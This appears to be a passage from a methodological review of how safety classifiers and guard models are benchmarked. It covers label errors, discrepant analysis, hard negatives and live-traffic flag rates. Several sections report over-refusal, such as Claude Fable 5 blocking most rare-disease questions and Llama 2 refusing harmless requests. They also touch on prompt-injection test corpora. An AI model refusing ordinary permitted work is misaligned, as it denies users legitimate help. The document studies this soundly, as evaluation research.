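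Reviewers overturned 77% of the labels behind the false negatives but only 3% of those behind the false positives. The prompts that the benchmark labels harmful include a request for a joke about men and one for a plan for world domination. Astroware suggests that annotators lean towards "harmful" when a prompt is borderline.

| HaloGuard model with 0.8 billion parameters | Before re-labelling | After re-labelling |
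|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| False negative rate | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity) | 90.9 | 95.3 |

Measured specificity therefore rose from 95.7% to 96.8%, although reviewers overturned almost none of the model's false positives. Astroware explains that the harmless class grew as reviewers moved mislabelled prompts into it. The number of prompts moved is the *y* in the formula for resolved specificity. Suppose the benchmark had 1,000 prompts labelled harmless, of which the model flagged 43. If reviewers removed one of the 43, about 300 prompts would have to join the harmless class to bring the false positive rate down to 3.2%. The model had passed all 300, because reviewers looked for wrong "harmful" labels only among the prompts it had missed.

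The benchmark's harmful class probably also includes harmless prompts that the model flagged. The evaluation still counts these as correct detections, although they are false alarms under the constitution. In the same example, 15 such prompts would bring the false positive rate back to 4.3%, and 100 would raise it to about 10%. Because annotators judged these prompts harmful, a classifier is more likely to flag them than ordinary harmless prompts.

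Astroware calls the re-labelled figures a "conservative lower bound", because reviewers did not reach every disagreement and left ambiguous cases as failures. That is true only of the disagreements, since errors among the agreements could make the real false positive rate higher than either figure. Green and colleagues' defence of discrepant analysis works for chlamydia because culture rarely labels a healthy person infected, but it doesn't apply here because the HaloGuard benchmark often labels harmless prompts harmful.

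Astroware generated the models' training data from the same constitution that the reviewers applied, so re-labelling against it can show how well a model follows Astroware's policy but will tend to settle policy disputes in the model's favour. The 95.3 is also not comparable with the scores of rival guard models, which Astroware left on the original labels. For the larger HaloGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, the report gives two starting false positive rates, 4.7% and 3.5%. That 1.2-point gap is larger than the 0.9-point drop from re-labelling, which lowered the rate from 3.5% to 2.6%.

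Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, draw a stronger conclusion from less evidence. They examined some of their small guard model's errors on five benchmarks and found false positives whose "safe" label is hard to defend, such as a prompt asking for help finding a hit man. They conclude that the model's true false positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate, but do not report how many labels they dispute.

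They also found the opposite mistake. The benchmarks label two harmless questions as unsafe, one about how to "wipe out the competition" and one about using copyrighted material ethically. The model flagged neither, but Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to flag innocent sentences containing alarming words. So it has probably flagged other harmless prompts that the benchmarks mislabel as unsafe, and each of those counts as a correct detection. Correcting all the labels could therefore raise or lower the false positive rate.

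### What blinding fixes

A reviewer who can see that the classifier flagged a message may be inclined to find something wrong with it. Astroware's account of the re-labelling describes no safeguard against this. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used one in *AI Security Leaderboard*, where they checked an automated judge that decides whether a model's answer gives real help with a dangerous request. Five experts had labelled 600 answers, one expert to each answer, and the judge disagreed with 84 of the labels. Reviewers labelled those 84 answers again, seeing only the request and the answer, not the first label, the judge's verdict or the kind of error.

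| | Before the second labelling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
| False negatives | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

The reviewers changed the labels of 2 of the 10 false positives and 16 of the 74 false negatives. Specificity rose from 97.1% to 97.7% and sensitivity from 71.5% to 76.4%. Some of the original labels were clearly unreliable. Experts had marked five answers from GPT-5.5 as harmful, and the blind reviewers overturned all five.

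Blinding removes the temptation to side with the judge or the first labeller, but reviewers still see only the disagreements. The coin toss in the earlier example was blind too, and it still raised the judge's score. Whenever a reviewer changes a disputed label, whether out of insight, carelessness or a different reading of a borderline answer, the new label matches the judge's and its score rises.

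Timm and colleagues' data suggest how many label changes this could miss. They had a second expert label another 20% of the sample, and the agreement coefficient was 0.80. Given how the labels were distributed, this means the two experts disagreed on about one answer in ten. At that rate, a second reading of all 600 answers would change about 60 labels. The blind review changed 18, so about 42 more changes would be expected among the 516 answers where the judge and the first label agreed.

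If those 42 changes were spread evenly and the second labels were taken as final, as they were for the disputed answers, there would be 23 false positives among 342 harmless answers and 85 false negatives among 258 harmful ones. Specificity would be about 93% and sensitivity about 67%, both lower than before any re-labelling. This is a rough estimate, since two experts can differ without the second being right. But it treats agreed and disputed answers alike, whereas the published correction uses the second label only where it can raise the judge's scores. Timm and colleagues used the extra labels only to measure consistency, not to correct the scores.

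### Re-reading some of the agreements

The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, then scale up the results as the Begg–Greenes correction does. The FDA's draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) includes this remedy and rejects accuracy figures based on re-checking disagreements alone, even if the re-check is perfect. Re-checking only the disagreements can show whether the new test or the old standard is right more often, but not by how much.

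Hawkins and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Meier, work through an invented example with 3,000 specimens. They apply a perfect third test to a random 200 specimens from each of the four groups.

| New test | Old standard | Specimens | Share diseased among the 200 | Estimated diseased | Estimated healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 | 90 |
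| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 | 360 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 | 170 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 | 340 |

The estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with an apparent 90% against the old standard. In the same table, the new test is negative on 510 of the estimated 960 healthy specimens, a specificity of 53%. Against the old standard, specificity is 40% (400 of 1,000). Correcting only the disagreements gives 61% (570 of 930), because the 90 healthy specimens on which both tests were wrongly positive are never counted as errors by the new test. Discrepant analysis replaces an estimate 13 points too low with one 8 points too high.

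The method used 800 third tests, whereas checking specimens at random would have taken 1,450 to estimate sensitivity with the same precision. But the FDA draft warns that the required sample can be so large that checking everything would be simpler.

For a safety team that mainly cares about specificity, the most useful agreements to re-read are the flagged cases labelled harmful, because any that are actually harmless are uncounted false alarms. There may be few enough to read in full. FAR.AI's sample had 186, so re-reading them all would have taken about twice as much work as re-reading the 84 disputed answers. Errors in unflagged cases labelled harmless mainly affect sensitivity.

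Including agreed cases in the review also improves the blinding, because reviewers can no longer assume that every case is in dispute. Re-checking still depends on the reviewers being more accurate than the original labels. If nobody can claim that, the FDA draft recommends publishing the uncorrected two-by-two table, describing the imperfect standard, and reporting how often the test agrees with it, without calling the results sensitivity and specificity. Re-reading a benchmark's labels without regard to any classifier's output avoids the selection problem.

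## Audits of the harmless class in safety benchmarks

Builders of safety benchmarks need thousands of harmless examples and can rarely afford to pay people to read them all. They take these examples from chat logs, instruction datasets, text written to be harmless, or conversations that several models agree are safe. A few teams have read some of the examples or looked for other signs that the labels were wrong. They found some wrong labels, but the way builders chose the harmless examples sometimes distorted specificity more than the wrong labels did.

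### Unread messages and borrowed instructions

Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat from a public chatbot demo and labelled 4,668 of the messages harmless without reading them. Probably few of these are toxic. If people found 470 toxic messages among those they did read, the estimated miss rate of one in 48 implies about ten more among the unread ones, or 0.2% of them. A classifier that flagged those ten would look slightly less specific than it is.

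The unread messages are also easy to classify, because a toxicity model had given them low scores. The harmless messages that people read had higher scores. Specificity would therefore be too high for the demo's traffic if measured only on the unread messages, and too low if measured only on the messages that people read. Combining the two groups restores the original mix of messages but adds about ten wrong labels.

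Instruction datasets are a safer source, and one small check supports treating them as harmless. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people label 850 model answers under a written safety policy. The three agreed on all 100 answers to ordinary instructions, and the published scores imply that they judged all 100 harmless. With a sample of 100, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3%.

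Those 100 answers were correctly labeled, but they were not a good test of specificity. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flagged one of them, for a specificity of 99%. It flagged 188 of the other 405 harmless answers in the collection, which models had given to disguised harmful requests, for a specificity of 54%. An evaluation that used only ordinary instructions would therefore overstate specificity for any service that attracts disguised harmful requests.

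### When three models agree

Mo and colleagues merged nine datasets into the GuardZoo benchmark. Three models agreed on 20,133 of its labels, and annotators from a data service company decided the other 12,327. The models had to agree on whether a conversation was safe and, if not, on which of 15 categories of harm it belonged to.

Models can agree more easily on a safe verdict than on an unsafe one, because a safe verdict needs no category, while 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category. The conversations that nobody read therefore probably include a large share of the safe ones. Mo and colleagues do not say how many of the 16,037 safe labels came from the models, but it must be at least 3,710, because people judged only 12,327 conversations in total.

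This is differential verification, because disputed conversations get the stronger reference standard, a trained reader, while undisputed ones get the agreement of three models. Mo and colleagues required annotators to pass an exam, reviewed an initial batch of 200 conversations, and had auditors check random samples of new annotations every day, but they report no human review of the labels on which the models agreed.

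The effect on apparent specificity depends on whether the guard model under test makes the same mistakes as the three voting models. Suppose it wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless conversations, so its true specificity is 95%. The table gives its apparent specificity after each of two mistakes that all three voters might make.

| The voters' mistake | Guard's errors unrelated to the voters' | Guard shares most of the voters' errors |
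|---|---|---|
| They label 300 harmless conversations unsafe | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| They label 300 harmful conversations safe | 92.8% | 94.9% |

In the first row, the unrelated guard flags 15 of the 300 mislabelled conversations and the similar guard flags 200. Those 200 false alarms count as correct detections, so the similar guard's specificity is overstated. In the second row, the unrelated guard catches 240 of the harmful conversations that the voters missed, and each one is scored as a false alarm. The similar guard catches only 30, so its score is close to its true specificity. In both rows, the guard that resembles the voters has a measured specificity about two points higher than the other guard's, although their true specificity is equal.

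Some guards in the GuardZoo experiments probably resemble the voters, because they learned from the voters' labels. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned most of the guards they compared on 80% of the benchmark's main pool and tested them on the other 20%. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model from Alibaba, from 77.0% to 89.2%. Some of that gain must come from learning the benchmark's definitions of harm, and some may come from learning the voters' habits. Testing on two held-out datasets cannot separate these effects, because the same three models voted on those labels too.

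If people read 300 randomly chosen conversations that the models had agreed were safe and found nothing harmful, the share of harmful conversations among those labeled safe would probably be below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations, again with none harmful. People would also need to read some of the conversations that the models agreed were unsafe, because any harmless ones there are left out of the specificity calculation.

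### Examples generated with a label

*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each containing a user's requests, the agent's use of tools and the results. Models generated the records in pairs, with the intended labels set before the text was written. In the unsafe version the agent succumbs to a planted risk, and in the safe version the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. After automatic filters removed faulty records, five of the researchers audited all 1,000, with two reviewing each record and a third settling disagreements.

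The auditors changed five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The audited benchmark has 503 safe records, so 500 were labelled safe before the audit, and one of those labels (0.2%) was wrong. That error could lower a guard's apparent specificity by at most 0.2 percentage points. The four harmless records labelled unsafe could raise it by up to about 0.8 points, because a guard that flagged them would be scored as making correct detections instead of false positives.

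Even one wrong label matters to a guard that raises very few false alarms. The published precision and recall of Llama Guard 3 imply about three false alarms among the 503 safe records, so one more would increase its false positive rate by a third. (It also caught fewer than 4% of the unsafe records.)

The five corrections to the safe or unsafe verdicts may be an undercount, because the reviewers were deciding whether a record supported the label it already had. They also changed the type of failure recorded for 67 of the 497 unsafe records (13%), but when three other people independently chose a type for 50 of the unsafe records, their choices differed from the audited label a third of the time. The undercount is probably smaller for the verdicts, because choosing between safe and unsafe is much easier than choosing among 14 types of failure, but Li and colleagues did not compare the audited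 verdicts with independent ones.

### Inherited labels and templates

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited the 5,000 records on which they had tested their own defence for models that use outside tools. The labels came from the source collections or from templates, and nobody had checked them. The defence can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Counting referrals as flags, it flagged 178 of the 1,521 records labelled benign, a false positive rate of 11.7%. (Counting only blocked texts would give 1.5%.)

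One audit examined a random eight of the 143 false positives that a simpler filter had not raised. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe, which the defence was wrong to flag. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which the defence was right to flag because the request had been mislabelled as harmless. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which a content policy might forbid but which is not a prompt injection.

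Harmful requests labelled benign make specificity look too low. If one in eight of the 143 had a wrong label, correcting them would reduce the false positive rate from 11.7% to about 10.6%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş caution that eight records are too few to estimate a rate, and one in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. They also read only records that the defence had flagged, so they could not find harmful requests that it had missed.

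The templates had a much larger effect, and in the opposite direction. Almost two-thirds of the corpus consists of existing texts inserted into one of five fixed templates that imitate messages between an agent and its tools. The template for benign texts is neutral, while the four for malicious texts contain phrases such as "hidden instruction". Most of these texts also appear in the corpus without a template, so the two versions could be compared directly.

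| Pairs of records | Flagged when the text stands alone | Flagged when the same text is in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| 747 benign pairs | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| 2,493 malicious pairs | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The defence had a specificity of 78.9% and a sensitivity of 85.8% on the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers. The wrapped records raised both by about nine percentage points, to 88.3% and 94.8% on the whole corpus. A rule that flagged only the four malicious wrappers would have had perfect specificity on this corpus and caught 73% of the attacks.

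Another flaw affected only sensitivity. The defence compares each text with a fixed set of reference examples, and 73% of those examples also appear in the test corpus. Among unwrapped malicious texts, sensitivity was 92% for those in the reference set and 83% for those outside it. The false positive rate was no lower for benign texts in the reference set.

### Apps that nobody removed

The harmless class can also consist of whatever moderators have not removed. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) studies 870,514 apps that earlier researchers had looked up twice. Apps still in the store at the second lookup count as stable, and the rest count as removed. The earlier researchers used these labels to train a model that predicts removal, as a guide to which apps pose a risk. But the stable class includes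 spam apps that Google has not yet caught, and the removed class includes apps that their developers withdrew.

The data do not record why any app disappeared, so Dobles Montalvan and colleagues could look only for suspicious labels. They used three automatic methods. One flags apps that are unusual for their label, another flags apps whose closest neighbours have the opposite label, and the third flags apps that a classifier would give the opposite label. All three methods flagged the same 7,598 apps, under 1% of the total.

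Apps flagged by both of the last two methods seemed to be mislabelled in both directions. The suspicious stable apps had gone an average of 580 days without an update, compared with 257 for other stable apps, and had fewer downloads and more signs of spam. The suspicious removed apps looked healthy. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both methods select apps whose features do not fit their labels.

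Dobles Montalvan and colleagues therefore checked how common the suspects, the apps with suspicious labels, were among apps whose labels two malware scanners supported. If the suspicious labels were wrong, suspects should be rare in this group. Among removed apps that the scanners rated as risky, suspects were as little as 0.43 times as common as expected. Among stable apps that the scanners rated as low-risk, they were about as common as expected after adjusting for app age. So the evidence of wrong labels is stronger for the removed class than for the harmless class.

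Uncaught spam in the stable class makes specificity look too low, because a model that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. The precision and recall of the removal model imply that it flags roughly 27% of stable apps. If 1% of stable apps were uncaught violators, and the model flagged them as often as it flags removed apps, its measured specificity would be less than half a percentage point too low. For a classifier with the same sensitivity but an actual false positive rate of 0.1%, the same contamination would raise the measured rate to about 0.8%. Withdrawn apps labelled as removed mainly make sensitivity look too low.

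### Errors and disagreements

Some of the "errors" found in these audits may only be disagreements, because harmfulness is partly a policy judgement. Results from CourtGuard give this view some support. In this system, language models argue over whether an answer breaks a written policy, and another model decides. CourtGuard flagged some answers that annotators had labelled safe in JailJudge and HarmBench, two benchmarks built around attempts to obtain harmful answers. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that the annotators had missed harmful content in "multiple instances", but give no rate.

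One answer in JailJudge recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. In another, a model enthusiastically agrees to write a fake news article that will cause panic. Suleymanov and colleagues consider both unsafe under the policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. If they are right, the original labels make specificity look too low for any guard that flags these answers. But like the reviewers of HaloGuard's errors, they checked labels that their own system disagreed with, and correcting those labels can only improve its score.

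The diabetes answer breaks a policy against misleading health claims, but a policy that covers only help with crimes would allow it. Suleymanov and colleagues found that CourtGuard's accuracy depends on the policy it is given. On JailJudge, one version scored 84.0% using the MLCommons policy alone and 88.7% with OpenAI's usage policies added. Readers applying a single policy can disagree too. The three annotators were unanimous on every answer to an ordinary instruction, but on only 64% of the answers to Puzzler, an attack that conveys a harmful request through indirect clues.

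Policy differences do not explain all the errors. Few policies would permit software for hijacking vehicles, and the 18-point gap between wrapped and unwrapped benign texts does not depend on what counts as harmful. Policy differences also distort specificity, even when neither the guard nor the labels are mistaken. If a guard's policy is stricter than the labels, some flags that are correct under its own policy will count as false positives. If its policy is looser, borderline cases that it should allow will be labeled harmful, so flagging them will not count as a mistake and its specificity will probably look too high.

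The evaluator can reduce this problem by having people relabel the harmless and harmful classes under the guard's own policy, without seeing the guard's output. The labelers will still disagree on some cases. The evaluator can keep these and report two figures, one for all the cases that most labelers consider harmless and one for only the cases that every labeler considers harmless.

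## The same classifier on easy and hard harmless cases

In the prompt-injection audit, a neutral template made the defence flag far fewer of the same harmless texts. Evaluators can study such effects by running one fixed classifier on several sets of harmless cases. Any difference in specificity between the sets must come from the cases or their labels. This method is safety research's closest equivalent to trying the carcinoembryonic antigen test on healthy people and then on patients with inflamed bowels.

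### One filter, two chemistry exams

*Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on examples that language models had written from a constitution of permitted and forbidden content. One version guarded a Claude model against requests and answers that could help someone make chemical weapons. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its specificity was therefore 98.5% on the MMLU questions and 74% on the GPQA questions. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap, since published exam questions seldom ask for help with a weapon.

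Anthropic's researchers think the filters may lack the chemistry knowledge needed to classify complicated technical text. They trained classifiers of several sizes, held robustness to attacks constant at 20%, and found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams. This supports their view that the problem will shrink as classifiers improve. But the complete system blocked more than 95% of held-out attacks, and the gain from size could be different at a setting stricter than 20%.

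To test more typical use than exam questions, the researchers also ran 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The guarded model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on random Claude.ai traffic. Some of the 3.4% may be correct blocks. Anthropic describes the conversations as benign, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected them for being about chemistry, not for being harmless. If a few users asked for something the constitution forbids, the measured specificity on this set would be too low.

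### Ordinary tasks and look-alikes

HERALD, the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, classifies a prompt from the internal activations of the language model that reads it. Its specificity (true negative rate) averaged 98.6% to 98.9% over the seven harmless datasets mentioned earlier, depending on which of four language models it used. It classified every programming task in Codex and every school mathematics problem in GSM8k as harmless. The average counts each dataset equally, so these two easy datasets raise it. With the Mistral model, leaving them out increases the average false positive rate from 1.4% to 2.0%.

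None of the seven datasets consists of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. HERALD's developers did test it on *XSTest* (2023), which has such prompts, but reported only F1 scores, from 90.8 to 95.8. F1 also falls when a detector misses harmful prompts, so specificity can't be determined from it alone. The specificity of 98.6% to 98.9% is therefore probably an overestimate for any service whose users often ask about sensitive subjects.

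Choosing harder harmless cases produces far worse figures. In *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested guards for systems that generate video with sound from text, images, audio and other video. They made 550 harmless controls by removing the harmful parts of harmful requests. They also used 428 image–text pairs from an existing benchmark, MMSafeAware, in which the image or text may look unsafe alone but the combination is harmless. The table gives the share of each set that three guards, including the team's own PerceptGuard, wrongly flagged.

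| Guard | All 550 controls | The 75 controls with only text and an image | The 428 look-alike pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptGuard | 8.6% | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.2% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 24.0% | 12.0% | 66.6% |

The look-alike pairs have the same format as the 75 text-and-image controls, so format cannot explain why PerceptGuard's false positive rate is eight times as high on the pairs. Results on the easier set do not reliably predict results on the harder one. Qwen3-Omni raised fewer than half as many false alarms as GuardReasoner-Omni on the 550 controls, but the two were almost equal on the look-alikes. Three other guards flagged between 56% and 78% of the pairs.

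A few of the controls could be harmful. Reviewers had judged each part of the original requests separately, and Jiang and colleagues labelled whatever remained after the removal as safe. But their benchmark also contains harmful requests made entirely of parts that are harmless alone. Any harmful controls would make specificity on that set look too low, so the true gap between the two sets would be larger than the measured one.

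### How builders make hard negatives, and who checks them

*XSTest* measures whether language models refuse safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Llama 2, for example, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. A guard with this fault might flag a question about how to kill a computer process.

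Builders of later test sets used models to write more prompts. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, reports that OKTest's builders collected more than 1,000 harmful words and had GPT-4 write questions containing them. People then corrected the grammar and checked that the questions were harmless. *aiXamine* uses 350 of these questions.

OR-Bench also uses models to check its prompts. A model writes toxic requests, then rewrites each one as five safe prompts that should still trigger refusals. Three other models vote on every rewritten prompt, and it enters the set if a majority judge it harmless. Since these judges can be overcautious, another model answers each prompt that fails the vote, and the prompt is still included if most of the judges consider the answer safe.

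The second route can admit harmful prompts. If the answering model refused a harmful request, the judges could approve the refusal as a safe answer, and the request would count as harmless. Such prompts make the specificity estimate too low. Harmless prompts that the judges reject at both stages never enter the set, which makes the estimate too high for guards that share the judges' mistakes.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, paired each hard negative with a harmful example. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from official policies, had models write examples that break each rule, and had the models rewrite those examples to comply with the rule while keeping the topic, so a guard cannot succeed by recognising the topic alone. But the pairing also puts every harmless example close to a harmful one, which is rarely true of real traffic.

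Human checking has not kept pace with this output. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models that listen to speech refuse harmless audio requests, used several language models to decide which items were harmless. Three people checked 50 items, a tenth of the set, and agreed only 84% of the time on one of the two questions about harmlessness. *AOR-Bench* cites this as a reason to rely on the models, which it describes as more consistent. But consistent judges can make the same mistake, as GuardZoo's three voters might.

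*Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports a more informative check on 320 harmless counterparts of harmful requests. Three annotators independently rated 100 of them, judging separately whether each request was harmful and whether it looked harmful. The ratings supported the harmless labels, but the average score for looking harmful was only 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper therefore treats the false refusal rate on these requests as evidence about ordinary traffic, and uses XSTest and a hard subset of OR-Bench to test harmless requests that look harmful. Without the question about appearance, this easy set could have been mistaken for a hard one.

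Sometimes harmless examples are too close to harmful ones for the labels to be usable. When Anthropic had models invent attacks as training data for its filters, the supposedly benign examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise. Anthropic left all the data from these invented attacks out of the training data for its chemical-weapons filters.

### Recent guards on hard negatives

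NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, grouped by how many such trigger words they contain. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), by the developers of LLaDA-Guard, reports results for LLaDA-Guard and several rival guards on this set. The reported percentages imply 113 prompts in each group.

| Guard | False positives with one trigger word | False positives with three trigger words |
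|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% (2) | 10.6% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% (4) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% (3) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

The counts are small, but Granite's false alarms rose sixfold as the prompts became more suspicious. Judged only by its specificity on the one-trigger prompts, it would have looked like an excellent guard. Even zero false alarms in 339 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

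Specificity can be misleading on its own, because a guard that flags almost nothing will pass any set of hard negatives. ShieldGemma had a perfect score, but on the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, the smaller of two ShieldGemma models caught none of the harmful examples about finance or law, and the larger caught 1.0% and 1.5%, respectively. The 19 guards that Kang and colleagues tested tended to miss harmful content rather than flag harmless content.

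The Arbiter guard, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), flagged 4.80% of the safe prompts in XSTest after training on a different dataset. A false positive rate this low is accurate only if nearly all the harmless labels are correct. Suppose that 5% of the cases labeled harmless in a hard set are actually harmful and that the guard catches 90% of them. A measured false positive rate of 4.8% would then correspond to a true rate of about 0.3%, while PerceptGuard's 42.5% on MMSafeAware would only fall to about 40%. Mislabeled cases therefore cannot explain the poor results on MMSafeAware, although they could explain most of the measured errors when the false positive rate is low.

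Professional questions can be hard negatives even when nobody designed them to be. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave Anthropic's model eight sets of medical and biological questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Claude Fable 5 refused 12.4% of specialist board exam questions, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 99.4% of 1,122 rare disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the rare disease cases and at most 0.4% of the questions in the other text sets.

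Most refusals seem to come from a separate filter, not from the model's own answer. All the rare disease refusals were blocks with no text. On the board exam, 87% of the refused responses were empty, and the rest contained clinical reasoning but were still blocked. But Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm the cause, so these figures may not measure the specificity of any one classifier.

Refusal rates also varied within a single exam. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. Based on these shares, the model refused about 30% of the basic science questions and about 3% of the rest. An evaluator who drew harmless medical questions only from the clinical part would measure a specificity of about 97%, while one who drew them only from basic science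 would measure about 70%.

Okonkwo and colleagues asked the 1,115 refused rare disease questions again without the sentence that cast the model as a clinical assistant, and the model still refused 90.7%. It usually refused questions about severe inherited metabolic disorders in children but answered many about autoimmune disease in adults. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for every refusal.

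### Weighting easy and hard cases by their share of traffic

Testing a classifier only on hard negatives understates its specificity in ordinary use, just as testing a diagnostic only on healthy controls overstates its specificity in a clinic. The problem is worse when benchmark builders choose prompts because they trigger refusals, as they did for OR-Bench. If the guard under test makes the same mistakes as the models the builders had in mind, the benchmark will contain an unusually large share of prompts that the guard gets wrong.

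Let *h* be the share of harmless traffic that consists of hard cases. Then

false positive rate in use = *h* × (rate on hard cases) + (1 − *h*) × (rate on easy cases)

This is the calculation behind the earlier toxicology example. Google DeepMind weighs the two kinds of error in a similar way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that use the internal activations of Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It measures "overtriggering", meaning false positives on prompts unrelated to cybersecurity, separately from false positives on hard negatives. The combined error score gives overtriggering a weight of 50 and false positives on hard negatives a weight of 2.

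Ordinary prompts far outnumber hard negatives in most services, so even a small rise in overtriggering on them affects many people. If the weights of 50 and 2 were traffic shares, hard negatives would make up about 4% of harmless prompts. Weights may also reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. The score is therefore useful for choosing a threshold, but it estimates specificity only if the weights come from measured traffic shares.

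Developers can also set separate limits on false positives for ordinary chats and for look-alikes. Anthropic chose the thresholds for its chemical-weapons filters by allowing at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. With separate limits, a good result on ordinary chats can't make up for a very poor one on look-alikes. But once developers have used a set to choose a threshold, their result on that set is no longer independent evidence of specificity.

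### When the share of hard cases is unknown

Few evaluators know *h*, and which of two classifiers is better can depend on it. Suppose classifier A, from the toxicology example, flags 20% of hard cases and 0.1% of easy ones, while classifier B flags 5% of hard cases and 0.5% of easy ones.

| Share of harmless traffic that is hard | False positive rate of A | False positive rate of B |
|---|---|---|
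| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| 20% | 4.08% | 1.40% |

Classifier A has higher specificity when hard cases make up less than about 2.6% of harmless traffic, and B has higher specificity above that. Developers of a general chatbot and of a tool for toxicologists could therefore reasonably choose different classifiers. An evaluator who doesn't know the share can still publish both rates and the share at which the choice changes. A single benchmark average doesn't show that the choice depends on the share *h*, because the benchmark's builders fixed *h* when they decided how many prompts of each kind to include.

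The overall flag rate can set an upper limit on *h*. Anthropic's chemistry filters added refusals on 0.38% of random conversations and flagged 26.05% of GPQA questions. If questions like those in GPQA made up more than about 1.5% of the conversations, they alone would have produced more refusals than the filters added. This limit is rough because the 0.38% comes from only 19 of 5,000 conversations, and a conversation is not the same unit as a question.

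A more direct method is to read a random sample of traffic and count the harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. If 100 of 2,000 harmless messages are hard, the true share is probably between 4% and 6%, and classifier A's false positive rate would be between 0.9% and 1.3%. The people reading the sample should decide which messages are hard without seeing the classifier's output. Otherwise they may call a message hard because the classifier flagged it, and the measured false positive rate will be too high on hard messages and too low on easy ones.

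A small hard set also makes the overall false positive rate uncertain. If an evaluator measured A's 20% on only 100 hard prompts, the true rate on hard cases could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Even with *h* known to be exactly 5%, the overall rate could then be from 0.8% to 1.5%.

Knowing a topic's share of conversations is not enough if the test questions differ from what users ask about it. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's conversations concern chemistry. Multiplying that share by the GPQA rate predicts that Anthropic's filters would wrongly block 0.52% of all conversations, more than the total increase in refusals that Anthropic measured. Using the 3.4% rate from real WildChat chemistry conversations predicts 0.07%. The topic shares and the hard cases both need to come from the service's own traffic, because a published set of hard negatives reflects what its builders found difficult.

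## Flag rates on live chatbot traffic

Developers often measure false alarms by running a classifier on real conversations, because live traffic contains easy and hard harmless messages in the proportions the classifier will receive in use. They presume that nearly all of these messages are harmless and report the share flagged as the burden on legitimate users. This avoids the errors of a badly chosen test set but leaves every label unverified, so specificity normally looks lower than it is, as it does with any unread pool.

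### Anthropic's two measurements

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's chemical-weapons filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, which is 19 extra refusals. Given chance variation in a sample of that size, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.23% to 0.59%. The paper does not report how many of the 19 were correct blocks and how many were false alarms. If all 19 conversations were harmless, the filters wrongly blocked 0.38% of conversations. If ten were real requests for help with a weapon, the filters wrongly blocked 0.18%.

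The 0.38-point figure excludes conversations that the filters flagged but the model would have refused anyway. That is reasonable for measuring inconvenience, since those users would have got no answer without the filters either. But the filters' own flag rate must be at least as high, and the figure misses false alarms on harmless conversations that the model would also have refused. This overlap may not be small, because the model alone refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry conversations. As an estimate of the filters' own false alarm rate, 0.38% could therefore be too high or too low.

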